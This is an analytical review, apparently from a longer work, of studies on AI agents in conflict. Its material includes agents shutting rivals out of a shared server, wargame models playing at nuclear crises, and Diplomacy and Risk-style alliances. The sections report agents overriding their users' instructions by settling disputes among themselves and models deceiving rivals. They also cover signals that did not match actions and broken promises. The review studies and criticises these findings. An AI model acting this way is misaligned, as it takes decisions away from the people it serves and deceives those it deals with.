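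The 98% figure covers only how the episodes ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, an agent shut the others out before making peace. It isn't clear how common this was. hyrax.dev claims that these models typically attacked first, while Anthropic reports this for "some runs" in one place and says it happened often in another. If the server were running a real business, an agent could do a lot of damage before making peace. Anthropic concludes that models better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating, and can resort to force more quickly.

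### How the fighting stopped

Many of the successful truces began when agents recognised that their rivals had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. The agents left messages in the shared code or in text files, apologised, removed their malicious programs and asked for a human to intervene. An Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had behaved badly.

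This fits the calculation with three explanations, in which evidence about a peer's orders improves an agent's guess about the peer's motives, but further losses don't, however many there are. Anthropic likewise attributes the worst escalation, by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, to the models' repeated failure to consider the goals of others. But the experiment doesn't establish that a better guess about motives caused the truces. An agent might have understood the conflict first and then offered peace, or understood it only after a peer apologised. Telling some groups at the start that their peers had different orders would show how much of the fighting was due to ignorance. If those groups fought just as hard, the clash of orders itself would be the main cause.

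The result is also limited because Mythos 5 agents met only copies of themselves, which were about as ready to make peace as they were. A Mythos 5 agent that stood down while an Opus 4.6 agent kept escalating might lose the server. The 98% could also come from a shared habit of proposing truces, which would be less useful against another developer's agent. Anthropic tested only its own models and expects agents in real use to behave less alike, because they will have different backgrounds and probably won't all be Claude.

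Anthropic also chose the conflicting tasks and gave the agents enough control over the server to shut each other out. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the study, points out that these two conditions rarely occur together in normal use.

### Peace at the users' expense

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents settled the conflict with a tournament, comparing how well the application performed in each language and letting the winner have the codebase. In the example Anthropic describes, the agent ordered to use Rust reasoned that Rust would probably win. It called the proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled" and reminded itself not to appear to be choosing a measure because it favoured Rust. The Go and TypeScript agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions.

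These agents cooperated with one another while two of them defected from their principals, by the definitions used for the drones that agree to disobey orders. *The Agents Called a Truce* makes a similar criticism, that the authority to decide whether the work was acceptable had passed from the users to the agents.

Two users had to lose whether the agents held a tournament or fought, since the server could not end up in three languages, and a tournament does less damage than a long fight. But the users lost their say over which language should win and by what standard. Someone who asks for TypeScript may care less about speed than about having a team that can maintain the program. A performance test ignores that reason, and it also favoured the agent that had proposed it.

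The losers' concession is also surprising, because they had been able to interfere with the Rust agent before the tournament and could presumably have done so again afterwards. Nothing seems to have bound them to their agreement to accept the result. They may have cared more about keeping an agreement than about finishing their assignments, or they may have judged that another round of fighting would fail. It is unclear from Anthropic's account which explanation is right. If they cared more about keeping an agreement, Mythos 5 agents would be easier to reconcile with each other, but a rival could also talk them out of their instructions by proposing a procedure that only looked fair.

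Anthropic sees a tension between wanting agents to make important decisions unsupervised and wanting them to stop and defer to a human when their instructions are ambiguous. An agent that never conceded would stay loyal to its user by continuing to fight, much as the older models did. The truces in which agents cleaned up and asked a human to intervene avoided both problems but caused a delay. Designed agreements could set this rule in advance, so agents would not have to discover it during a conflict.

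## Signals, threats and deception between AI leaders in simulated crises

The agents on Anthropic's server usually attacked first and explained themselves later. Leaders of states in a crisis tend to announce beforehand what they will do if the other side doesn't back down. The threat is useful only if the other side believes it. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) studied these threats by having language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. All of its evidence comes from a simulation with fictional states.

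### What makes a threat believable

Suppose state A threatens a nuclear strike if state B occupies a border province. If B occupies it and A does nothing, B gains 3 points and A loses 3. If A strikes, both lose 10. Once B holds the province, A does better by accepting the loss, so B has no reason to believe the threat. The strategist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1960s that to make a threat credible, a state must communicate its resolve and limit its own future options, as well as have weapons. For example, if A hands the decision to a machine that strikes automatically, A can no longer choose to accept the loss, and B should stay out.

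A can deter B without being certain to strike. If B expects a strike with probability q, occupying the province is worth 3(1 − q) − 10q on average, which is negative when q is above 23%. A leader who seems a little irrational can therefore deter a rival with a threat that a rational leader would not carry out. Schelling called this the "rationality of irrationality", and US President Richard Nixon's "madman theory" relied on the same idea.

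But B must also be safe if it complies. If A might strike with probability r even when B stays out, staying out costs B 10r on average, and the threat works only if

q ≥ (3 + 10r)/13.

When r is 10%, q has to be at least 31%. If A is equally likely to strike whatever B does, the threat gives B no reason to stay out.

Herman Kahn, another strategist of the period, described escalation as a ladder with 44 rungs. Some gaps between rungs are *firebreaks*, thresholds that both sides treat as especially serious, such as the first use of a nuclear weapon. A state has *escalation dominance* if it can credibly threaten to climb to the next level and so force its opponent to retreat. Payne's version of the ladder has 30 options:

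| Value | Options |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
| 0 | Return to pre-crisis positions |
| 3 to 100 | Eleven diplomatic, economic and conventional military steps |
| 125 to 350 | Four nuclear signals and threats |
| 450 | A tactical nuclear strike on a military target |
| 575 and 725 | A nuclear attack on a homeland base; multiple tactical strikes |
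| 850 and 950 | A threat to destroy major cities; a final warning |
| 1000 | A nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

The models saw verbal descriptions of the options but not their numerical values. Payne counts every action at 450 or above as nuclear use, although the options at 850 and 950 are threats. In three cases, a player made one of these threats before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so his figures for nuclear use may be slightly too high.

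### How the games worked

GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total. One state, Alpha, had better technology and more nuclear weapons, while the other, Beta, had a larger army. Seven scenarios set the cause of the crisis, such as a test of alliances or a race for minerals.

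In each turn, a model assessed the situation and its rival's honesty, then forecast the rival's next action. It then chose a *signal*, a public announcement of what it would do, and an *action*, which did not have to match the signal. Both sides chose at the same time. Each model could see its rival's signals and actions from the last five turns, and serious deceptions stayed visible for longer.

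The side with the higher action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of 5 points won the game. Otherwise, play stopped after 40 turns or at the scenario's deadline, and the side with more territory won. Payne also added accidents. Whenever a player took an action at 125 or above, the simulation had a 5–15% chance of raising it by one to three rungs. Only that player knew the escalation was accidental.

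### Announcements and actions

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action matched signal | 71.7% | 75.3% | 50.0% |
| Action exceeded signal | 17.8% | 9.9% | 24.2% |
| Action fell short of signal | 10.5% | 14.8% | 25.8% |
| Rivals rated its recent signals highly credible | 51% | 52% | 21% |
| Rivals rated its longer-term resolve highly credible | 46% | 51% | 26% |
| Games in which it reached 450 or above | 86% | 64% | 79% |
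| Games in which it reached 850 or above | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Games in which it reached 1000 | 0% | 14% | 7% |

Gemini sometimes escalated more than it had announced and sometimes less, and its rivals trusted it least. Payne calls it "the madman", partly because it described its unpredictability as a strategy in 29% of turns. Some of this came from the script, since the profile of Beta's leader says he is unpredictable and decides by intuition "with bravado", and Gemini repeated these words. But each model played both leaders, and Payne reports that they kept their styles in both roles. According to a footnote, one of the remarks Payne uses to illustrate Gemini's approach comes from a game between two Claudes.

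Whether Claude did what it signaled depended on the stakes. Its actions matched its signals 84% of the time below 200 on the ladder, but exceeded them 70% of the time between 200 and 500 and 60% of the time above 500. Payne concludes that Claude deliberately built trust when little was at stake and exploited it later.

Payne's measure of consistency probably produces part of this pattern. An action within 50 points of the signal counts as a match. Announcing comprehensive sanctions (30) and then launching a ground offensive (70) is therefore a match, but announcing a nuclear threat (350) and then carrying out a tactical strike (450) is not. Payne also seems to sort the figures by the action taken. Few possible signals are higher than a very high action, so high actions will tend to exceed signals under almost any strategy. Accidents may add to the effect, because at least one of Payne's examples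 lists the action after an accident had raised it.

Claude sometimes escalated far beyond what it had signalled. In turn 40 of one game it announced 175 and chose 850, a gap too large to be an accident. Payne quotes its reasoning as an open acknowledgement of the strategy, but Claude wrote that it was going "significantly above my predicted opponent action", which compares its action with its forecast of GPT-5.2's move and does not mention its own signal. Payne's prompt required the models to explain that comparison. The percentages are therefore weaker evidence of deliberate trust-building than they appear.

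### Threats without concessions

Nuclear threats usually did not make a rival retreat. After nuclear-level actions (125 or above), the opponent de-escalated in the next turn 25% of the time. For actions at 450 or above, Payne reports 18% in his main text but 14% (4 of 28 cases) in an appendix. Opponents de-escalated at a similar rate, 27%, after explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that" (77 of 285). GPT-5.2 made 241 of those 285 threats.

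Payne counts the other 208 as failures, including those where the opponent stayed at the same level. But a threat to retaliate against a further advance has succeeded if the opponent goes no further. Payne also doesn't say how often players de-escalated when nobody had threatened them. The figures show that threats rarely produced a retreat, but without that comparison they don't show that threats made escalation more likely.

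None of the models chose any of the eight concessions, even when they were losing. The mildest option they used was a return to pre-crisis positions, which they chose 45 times (6.9% of actions). Payne finds the lack of concessions "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming", and suggests that training may have taught models how to escalate but not how to give in. Another possibility is that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

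The rules may explain more simply why the models refused to concede. One side's gain in territory was always the other's loss, and the side that chose the lower action lost territory. Conceding could limit the damage to a player's forces, but it could not produce a settlement that left both sides better off. The scenarios also discouraged conceding. The alliance scenario, for instance, warned that backing down would set off a cascade of defections. The models' refusal would be more informative in a game where compromise could benefit both sides.

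Winning is also an odd measure of success in a nuclear crisis. When GPT-5.2 played itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling (125) in 40 turns, and the game ended with a territorial difference of only 0.48. Payne describes this as mutual passivity, but it would have been the best result of the tournament for the people living in the two states, because it was the only one of the 21 games without an action at 450 or above.

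The models also never told their rivals that an escalation had been accidental, although the prompt invited them to consider it. Accidents occurred 46 times, in 18 of the games, and the rivals treated them as deliberate. Whether that was a mistake depends on the player's record. Suppose that accidents raise 10% of the actions that would otherwise have matched the signal. If a player deliberately exceeds its signals 5% of the time, there is about a 66% chance that an unexpected escalation is an accident. If it deliberately exceeds them half the time, the chance is only 9%. An honest player that explained an accident therefore had a good chance of being believed, while Gemini had a much smaller one.

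### A strike after eighteen turns

Payne's main example of a reputation that misled a rival is a game between GPT-5.2, as Alpha, and Gemini, as Beta. The scenario told both leaders that their opponent wanted to overthrow their government, and set a deadline of 20 turns. In Payne's account, GPT-5.2 spent 18 turns signalling high and acting low. The game ended as follows:

| Turn | GPT-5.2's signal | GPT-5.2's choice | Result |
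|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Deploy tactical nuclear weapons (175) | The same | 175 |
| 18 | Nuclear threat (350) | Full-scale conventional assault (80) | 80 |
| 19 | Multiple tactical strikes (725) | The same | Raised by accident to 1000 |

Gemini expected GPT-5.2 to make an all-out conventional effort in turn 19 but avoid nuclear weapons. It cited its own "95% nuclear superiority" and GPT-5.2's habit of threatening more than it carried out. The attack on Beta's cities ended the game.

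Payne argues that GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation to strike when Gemini least expected it. But in turn 19, the decisive turn, GPT-5.2 chose exactly what it had announced. It isn't clear whether Gemini could have seen the announcement in time. According to one of Payne's appendices, players saw each other's signals before acting, but according to another, they saw them only a turn later. If Gemini saw the announcement, GPT-5.2 gave a true warning that Gemini didn't believe. If not, the signal had no effect on the outcome.

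In the reasons that Payne quotes, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was losing on territory and had to match an expanded nuclear attack it expected from Gemini. Those reasons don't mention its reputation. Gemini had noted by turn 8 that somebody had already used nuclear weapons, so GPT-5.2's strike wasn't the first. GPT-5.2's "restraint" in turn 18 was a full-scale conventional assault. Its empty threats probably helped to mislead Gemini, but the evidence doesn't show that it planned this.

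Gemini wrongly treated its rival's past behaviour as a fixed habit. A player that is behind can wait with ten turns left, but it has to act when only two remain.

### What a deadline changes

Twelve of the games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the other nine were open-ended. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games against other models but 75% of those with a deadline, while Claude's win rate fell from 100% to 33%. With a deadline, the highest level GPT-5.2 reached in a typical game rose from 175 to 900.

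The percentages come from very few games. GPT-5.2 lost four open-ended games and won six of eight with a deadline. If its six wins and six losses were shuffled at random, all four open-ended games would be losses about 3% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation but can't be ruled out. Three of the four losses were against Claude, which beat everyone in open-ended games. The change also looks less extreme in Payne's figures for the average action. GPT-5.2's average rose from 78 to 200 under a deadline, which made it about as aggressive as Claude (198) and Gemini (180).

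The rules rewarded last-minute escalation, because on the last turn a rival could no longer retaliate, destroyed forces no longer mattered, and the higher action still gained territory. In the race for minerals, where the side with more territory at turn 15 would win everything, GPT-5.2 observed that "there is no future turn to recover". It chose a tactical nuclear strike and won. Claude also escalated at the last minute, jumping to 850 in turn 40 and describing its position as catastrophic. Payne classes that game as open-ended, but the players knew that 40 turns was the maximum. Claude won all its open-ended games, so the jump apparently saved it.

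Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios they came with. In the first-strike scenario, the models were told that success required "decisive nuclear action", and in the regime scenario, that "all options must be considered". GPT-5.2 reached 1000 only in these two scenarios. The minerals scenario is better evidence for the effect of a deadline because its description doesn't mention nuclear weapons, and GPT-5.2 still won both of its games there with actions that peaked between 450 and 725.

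The best test would be to run the same scenario with and without a deadline, and Payne seems to have done some of this. He quotes GPT-5.2 from turn 40 of a minerals game, which should have ended at turn 15, and says that the model held back in the first-strike scenario before he enforced the deadline. But his tournament tables do not include these games.

Accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's full nuclear wars. It had chosen 725 in one game and 950 in the other, and accidents raised both to 1000. The only deliberate choice of 1000 was Gemini's, in turn 4 of a first-strike game. The forum post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that accidents could only escalate and that Payne's charts count the results in the models' records. Payne says several times that accidents caused these wars, but he also writes that GPT "proved willing to reach 1000", which its choices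 don't show.

Payne suspects that training on human feedback makes GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate until defeat is close, and that this reluctance limits how far it goes even then. This would explain why it stopped short of 1000 and said it was avoiding population centres. But he has no access to the training, and he notes that other differences between the models could produce the same behaviour.

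### Are the models aggressive, or the games?

Language models had escalated in earlier simulations too. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues tested five models in a wargame. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reports in a policy brief on the study that all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, in some cases as far as nuclear use. The most escalatory model was the only one not trained on human feedback, which fits Payne's suspicion, although a single model is weak evidence. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

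One explanation is that models learn to escalate from their training text. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, point out that the literature on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and much less about how to end a war or tolerate defeat. Governments also overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. Panda and Reddie conclude that such games provide data about language models but little evidence of how human leaders would behave.

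*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) suggests that the goals set by the game matter more. League and Dawson simulated a crisis between two nuclear-armed states whose AI players set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of picking from a menu. The players avoided war, and did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

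If training texts alone caused escalation, it should have appeared in all three versions. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and don't name the models. Their games also differ from Payne's in the goals and the form of the moves, so they can't tell which difference mattered. They propose running one scenario a few hundred times with one model, varying the goals and the form of the moves separately.

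The largest related test uses single questions and has no opponent. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 76 escalation scenarios in many variants, five times each. The models included GPT-5.2 and newer versions of Claude and Gemini than Payne used. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Each model chose nuclear threats in 8–22% of its answers.

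This can be reconciled with Payne's finding of nuclear use in 95% of games, because his games averaged about 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision were independent, a 2% chance of nuclear use per decision would lead to it in 47% of games, and a 9% chance would lead to it in 95%. According to the forum post, one of Payne's charts shows that no model chose 450 or above in more than 11% of its actions. Payne's players were still more aggressive than those in the benchmark, but by much less than the headline figures imply.

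The benchmark also shows that results depend heavily on details that Payne's tournament could test only a few times. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed in just 43% of cases (47% for GPT-5.2), so a replay of one of his games might well have ended differently. The average rate of nuclear threats and use was 10% when the model advised the United States and 31% when it advised North Korea, with nothing else changed. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic strike raised GPT-5.2's rate by 4.2 percentage points. That increase is small compared with the model's change under deadlines, which suggests that alarming language alone doesn't explain the change, though Payne's scenarios were more extreme than a couple of added sentences.

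Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) adds that Payne did not use the developers' top-tier models, which a defence ministry presumably would use. Newer versions have since replaced all three models. The deadline effect is the result most worth testing on the newer versions, because a model that looks restrained in a long evaluation could behave very differently when it believes it has one last chance to avoid defeat.

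## How alliances between AI agents form, shift and break

Payne's simulated crises had two sides, so each leader only had to decide how far to escalate. With three or more agents, each can also choose whom to side with, and an agent can lose everything if the others ally against it, even if it is no weaker than before.

### When a coalition is stable

A *coalition* is a subset of agents that act together, possibly against the rest. It is stable if no group of agents would all gain by leaving their current partners to form a new coalition.

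Suppose three agents with strengths of 4, 3 and 2 compete for a prize of 9. A coalition needs more than half of the total strength to win, so no agent can win alone. The members of the winning coalition divide the prize in proportion to their strength.

| Winning coalition | Strongest (4) gets | Middle (3) gets | Weakest (2) gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest and middle | 5.14 | 3.86 | 0 |
| Strongest and weakest | 6 | 0 | 3 |
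| Middle and weakest | 0 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| All three | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The two weaker agents ally because each gets more with the other than with the strongest agent, which would take a larger share. If they joined the strongest agent instead, the middle agent's share would fall from 5.4 to 3.86 and the weakest agent's from 3.6 to 3. The strongest agent therefore can't draw either of them away, and it gets nothing.

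War damage then cuts the middle agent's strength from 3 to 2. The two allies now have exactly half the total strength, 4 of 8, so they no longer win. Each could get 3 by joining the strongest agent, which would get 6 with either of them, so both now seek to join it. The alliance ends without any agent breaking a promise or changing its goals. It would have kept its majority after any smaller loss, so it could have looked secure until just before it failed. The strongest agent also has a reason to inflict the damage, since its payoff rises from 0 to 6.

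The first alliance is stable only because the sharing rule is fixed. If the agents could bargain over shares, no division would be stable while any two of them can win, because two agents could always ally against a third that has a share and split it. After the damage, every winning coalition needs the strongest agent, so the other two would compete to join it by accepting smaller shares, until the strongest agent kept nearly the whole prize.

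### What the proofs cover

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, give conditions under which coalitions of language-model agents become stable. They define *core stability*, the kind used above, but their proofs cover only *Nash stability*, which means that no single agent would rather join another coalition or work alone.

An arrangement can be Nash-stable without being core-stable, or the reverse, as the original example shows. If all three agents share the prize, the arrangement is Nash-stable because none gains by leaving alone, but it isn't core-stable because the two weaker agents would gain by leaving together. The alliance those two would form is core-stable but not Nash-stable, because the strongest agent would like to join it and Nash stability doesn't depend on whether the members would let it in.

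In the model that Guo and his co-authors use, a coalition is worth the average of its best scores in mathematics, factual knowledge and logic, minus a cost of coordination that grows with its size. Each member gets an equal share. The first theorem guarantees a Nash-stable arrangement under four conditions:

- If two coalitions are not equally good for an agent, their values to it differ by at least some gap δ (unrelated to the discount factor).
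- Any move that benefits the agent making it also raises the combined value of all coalitions.
- Replacing a member with one that is at least as good at everything never makes a coalition worse.
- Agents reliably recognise the better of two coalitions when the difference exceeds ε, and ε is less than half of δ.

Every move then raises the combined value, which can't rise forever, so the moves must stop. In the experiment, δ was about 0.08, so this guarantee required ε to be below 0.04. The researchers estimated ε at 0.14 to 0.22 for the models they tested (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B), so the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

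The second theorem replaces the guarantee with a minimum probability, which depends on how consistently agents answer the same question and assumes that their decisions are independent. Guo and colleagues calculate a minimum of about 35%. With their best prompt, which took each agent through five steps of comparing coalitions, 73.2% of episodes ended in a Nash-stable arrangement, compared with 41.8% when they only asked for a preference. The 35% figure is partly empirical, because one of its factors (0.90) came from the same experiment. With the theoretical minimum for that factor, the bound falls to about 15%, which almost any result would satisfy.

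By the published formula and skill scores, each of the six agents would get between 0.51 and 0.57 by working alone and at most 0.19 in a pair, so the only stable arrangement would be all six working alone. Yet in one episode counted as stable, an agent gave up working alone to join two others. This could happen because the researchers tested stability by asking the agents whether they wanted to move. The 73.2% figure therefore measures how often agents wanted to stay in their groups, even though those groups may have served them badly.

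The agents were answering quiz questions together and had no opponent, and the theory assumes they report their preferences truthfully. In a conflict, an agent may have good reason to hide which side it prefers.

### Sharing resources with an ally

An ally can also help by handing over resources. *Forming Alliances in the Fog of War* (Hakobyan, Shah and Marden, 2026) studies cases where this benefits the giver as well as the recipient. It uses a *General Lotto game*, in which two opponents spread limited resources over several contests and whoever commits more to a contest wins it. A side with half its opponent's resources can expect to win a quarter of the total value, and a side with twice its opponent's resources can expect three quarters.

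Two allies fight the same enemy in separate sets of contests, and the enemy divides its resources between them. In the paper's main example, the weaker ally has 0.4 units and fights over contests worth 12. The stronger has 1.2 units and fights over contests worth 10, and the enemy has 1 unit. The paper's formulas give these results if the stronger ally hands over 0.2 units:

| | Before the transfer | After the transfer |
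|---|---|---|
| Enemy resources sent against the weaker ally | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Enemy resources sent against the stronger ally | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Value the weaker ally wins | 3.16 | 4.24 |
| Value the stronger ally wins | 9.00 | 9.24 |

The gift makes the weaker ally harder to beat, so the enemy moves resources towards that ally and away from the giver. The giver loses a sixth of its resources but faces over a third less opposition.

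Earlier work had shown that such transfers exist when everyone knows everyone's strength. Hakobyan and colleagues ask when both allies can be sure of gaining if they know the enemy's strength, or each other's, only within some margin. In the example, both allies are sure to gain from a small enough transfer if their estimate of the enemy's strength is off by less than about 24% in either direction.

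The limit comes from the chance that the enemy is weaker than expected. An enemy with less than 0.76 units already sends everything against the weaker ally, so the stronger ally wins all its contests anyway and a small gift gains it nothing. A stronger enemy would also spoil the deal, but only if it were about 52% stronger than expected.

Uncertainty about the ally does less harm, and the same deal still works with a margin of error of up to about 74%. The receiver doesn't need to know the giver's strength, because any gift that helps the giver in this game also helps the receiver. The giver only has to worry that the receiver is already strong enough to attract the enemy's whole force.

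Hakobyan and his co-authors also prove that some games allow a safe transfer at every level of uncertainty short of 100%. They don't show that such games are common, and in their illustrations the range of suitable games shrinks as uncertainty grows. The result is mathematical, and they tested no AI agents. It assumes exactly two allies and an enemy that knows everything, including the size of the gift. The allies fight on separate fronts, so the receiver can't turn the gift against the giver. The giver benefits from the enemy's reaction, so it doesn't need the receiver to keep any promise.

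### Broken promises in Diplomacy

Most alliances depend on promises, and researchers often study such alliances with the board game Diplomacy. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules. Seven players compete for a majority of 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They negotiate in private, and their agreements are not binding. A player can order a unit to support another player's attack, so weaker players can combine against a stronger one.

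The best-known AI player of the board game Diplomacy is Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022. It combined a language model of 2.7 billion parameters (small by today's standards) with separate planning software, and played at human level. A later analysis attributed its success mainly to its planning and less to its ability to communicate.

Cicero needed special training on human games. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built software that lets ordinary language models play Diplomacy without such training. They tracked the promises of four models, each playing France in eight games, while a small model, Devstral-Small, played the other six countries. The table shows the percentage of promises each model broke.

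| | Support another's units | Join an attack | Not attack | Stay neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 74.4 | 62.3 | 34.1 | 25.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.8 | 59.8 | 18.9 | 10.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 71.8 | 61.6 | 49.3 | 29.9 |
| Mistral Small | 76.0 | 78.1 | 28.7 | 23.2 |

All four models broke 60–78% of their promises to support or attack, but far fewer of their defensive and neutral promises. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understood the strategic disadvantage of each promise and broke those that would most limit their freedom.

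Incompetence could also explain much of this pattern. A player can stay neutral by doing nothing, but it has to issue a correct order to support an ally, and the researchers counted a failure to act as a broken promise. They also found that models rarely ordered support and often got the order wrong. With the basic prompt, 59% of Mistral Small's orders told a unit to stay where it was, which keeps a promise of neutrality but breaks a promise to attack. The figures therefore measure how reliable these models were as allies, but not how often they meant to betray one.

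The figures are also approximate. One copy of GPT-4o identified the promises and another judged whether the model had kept them. The researchers compared three such judges on 50 messages and found only moderate agreement.

Alliances in these games shifted with power, as in the example with three agents. Other players' attitudes towards a country usually worsened as its army grew. OpenAI's o3 was an exception, keeping good relations even with a large army. Duffy and his co-authors suspected that these friendships held o3 back from taking its allies' territory, so they also ran games without negotiation. o3 beat Kimi K2 by 3.1 points in those games, and by a statistically insignificant 0.65 points in games with negotiation. This fits their suspicion, but they don't report testing whether the difference between the two gaps is statistically significant.

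### Temporary alliances in a conquest game

Diplomacy rewards planning so heavily that it can hide differences in how well agents negotiate. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu et al., 2026) therefore introduces a simpler game based on Risk. Four players fight over 12 territories, and each has a secret objective to conquer two particular regions. Players see only the territories they hold or border. They can negotiate privately and send troops to one another, but the first to reach its objective wins alone, so every alliance is temporary.

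In one game, Yellow hid from Blue that their objectives conflicted, and it allied with both Blue and Green. It then persuaded Blue to attack Green. When Blue later betrayed it, Yellow pretended to forgive Blue, restored the alliance and used Blue's support. It betrayed Blue on turn 17 and won.

The AI players came from a pool of six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On average they kept 70.2% of their agreements and, judging by their private reasoning, sent a deceptive message in 20.2% of negotiations. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest players, kept more agreements (77.7%) but also deceived more often (31.2%). An agent can keep every agreement while lying about its objective, as Yellow did to Blue at first, so a partner that checks only whether agreements are kept would miss such deception.

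O'Neill and colleagues also had 40 people play against the models. Humans kept 65.4% of their agreements. They describe humans in their summary as significantly less reliable, but the difference from the average AI player could easily be due to chance, and only the gap between humans and Gemini 3.1 Pro is clear. Humans bargained harder, promising to send troops in about one in 16 deals, compared with more than one in three for the average AI player. They also won 41.5% of their games, while the AI players won 22% from the same positions.

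The researchers then changed how an AI player negotiated:

| Change | Share of games won |
|---|---|
| None | 22.2% |
| No negotiation | 12.3% |
| Only one negotiating partner | 16.7% |
| Prompt to bargain more aggressively | 30.9% |
| Prompt to seek more support | 30.9% |
| Prompt to deceive when necessary | 32.7% |

An agent that could not negotiate won about half as often, presumably because its opponents could still ally with each other. Being able to change partners also helped. The gain from deception probably depends on the other players being less deceptive. If all four players received the same prompt, they would each win at most a quarter of the games on average, rather than a third, and might lose the benefits of honest deals.

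### Factions that follow a label

The agents in these games had reasons to take sides, but *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma et al., 2026) found that groups also split when nobody gains from it. The researchers put 9 to 25 agents from up to five open-weight model families, such as Gemma and Qwen, in two games with a common goal. In one, at least three quarters of the agents had to vote for the same leader. In the other, they had to vote members out one at a time until only a few remained. Nobody gained by becoming leader or lost by being voted out.

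In each round, every agent cast a vote and sent it with a short message to two others. The researchers recorded which agents adopted the votes they received, looked for clusters in these patterns and scored how closely the clusters matched the model families. A score near 0 means that the clusters are unrelated to the families, and a score of 1 means that they match exactly.

| What agents saw | Leader election | Voting members out |
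|---|---|---|
| No labels | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
| True family names | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
| False family names | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |

When the researchers gave agents false labels, such as describing a Qwen agent as Gemma, the factions mostly followed those labels. Factions also formed when colours replaced the model names, so the reputations of the model families can't be the whole explanation. Agents did not seem to recognise members of their own model family by writing style. In a separate test, models tended to assign higher probability to the votes of peers with the same visible label.

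Factions made it harder for groups to reach decisions. If nine agents split into three families of three, for example, two families voting together have only six votes, one short of the seven they need. Across the two games, groups with labels needed on average 30% more rounds and generated 55% more text, and they succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 96% for groups without labels. In the game of voting members out, groups of twelve with true labels succeeded 61% as often as those without labels. Labels also made groups less accurate on a benchmark of difficult science questions, where the elected leader's answer counted for the whole group.

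It is too early to call this loyalty or hostility, because the agents had to agree on one of many equally good candidates, and a label gives them an easy way to narrow the choice. If each family does this separately, the agents fail to coordinate. The models were also fairly small, with at most 35 billion parameters. Del Giudice and colleagues did not test agents with something to lose. Such agents might ignore the labels or rely on them more.

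### Cooperation between similar agents

Similarity can also give agents a reason to cooperate, because an agent can't exploit a partner that always makes the same choice. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026) extends this reasoning to partners that are only partly alike.

Suppose that two agents plan to cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, and one considers defecting. It believes that with probability b its partner will make the same switch. Cooperating pays R, while defecting pays P if the partner switches too and T if it doesn't. Cooperation is therefore at least as good if

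R ≥ bP + (1 − b)T, or b ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

This is the same threshold as for the discount factor in the repeated game, again 0.5 with the standard payoffs. In the repeated game the agent expects its partner to respond in the next round, while here it treats its own choice as evidence of what its partner is doing now. *Evidential decision theory* accepts this reasoning, but *causal decision theory* rejects it because the agent's choice doesn't affect its partner's, and so recommends defection whatever b is.

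Kundu et al. told each of nine models how similar it was to its partner, from 0% to 100%, and asked it to choose between cooperating and defecting ten times at each level. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level because it tended to treat its partner as a separate decision-maker. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of its decisions at 80% similarity but stopped cooperating at higher levels. GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection throughout.

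In their written reasoning, the models regularly mentioned maximising their own payoff and rarely mentioned the welfare of both players, which suggests self-interest more than loyalty to their own kind. They responded to similarity scores with little regard for which test the researchers had used to calculate them, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 even responded to scores that represented random noise. When models read another model's reasoning and judged the similarity themselves, they consistently rated it high. An agent that falsely claims to be similar might therefore win cooperation and then defect.

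Kundu and colleagues found that cooperation became much harder to achieve with more than two players. Similarity may therefore be more helpful in forming an alliance between two agents than in forming a large coalition.

### Sellers against buyers

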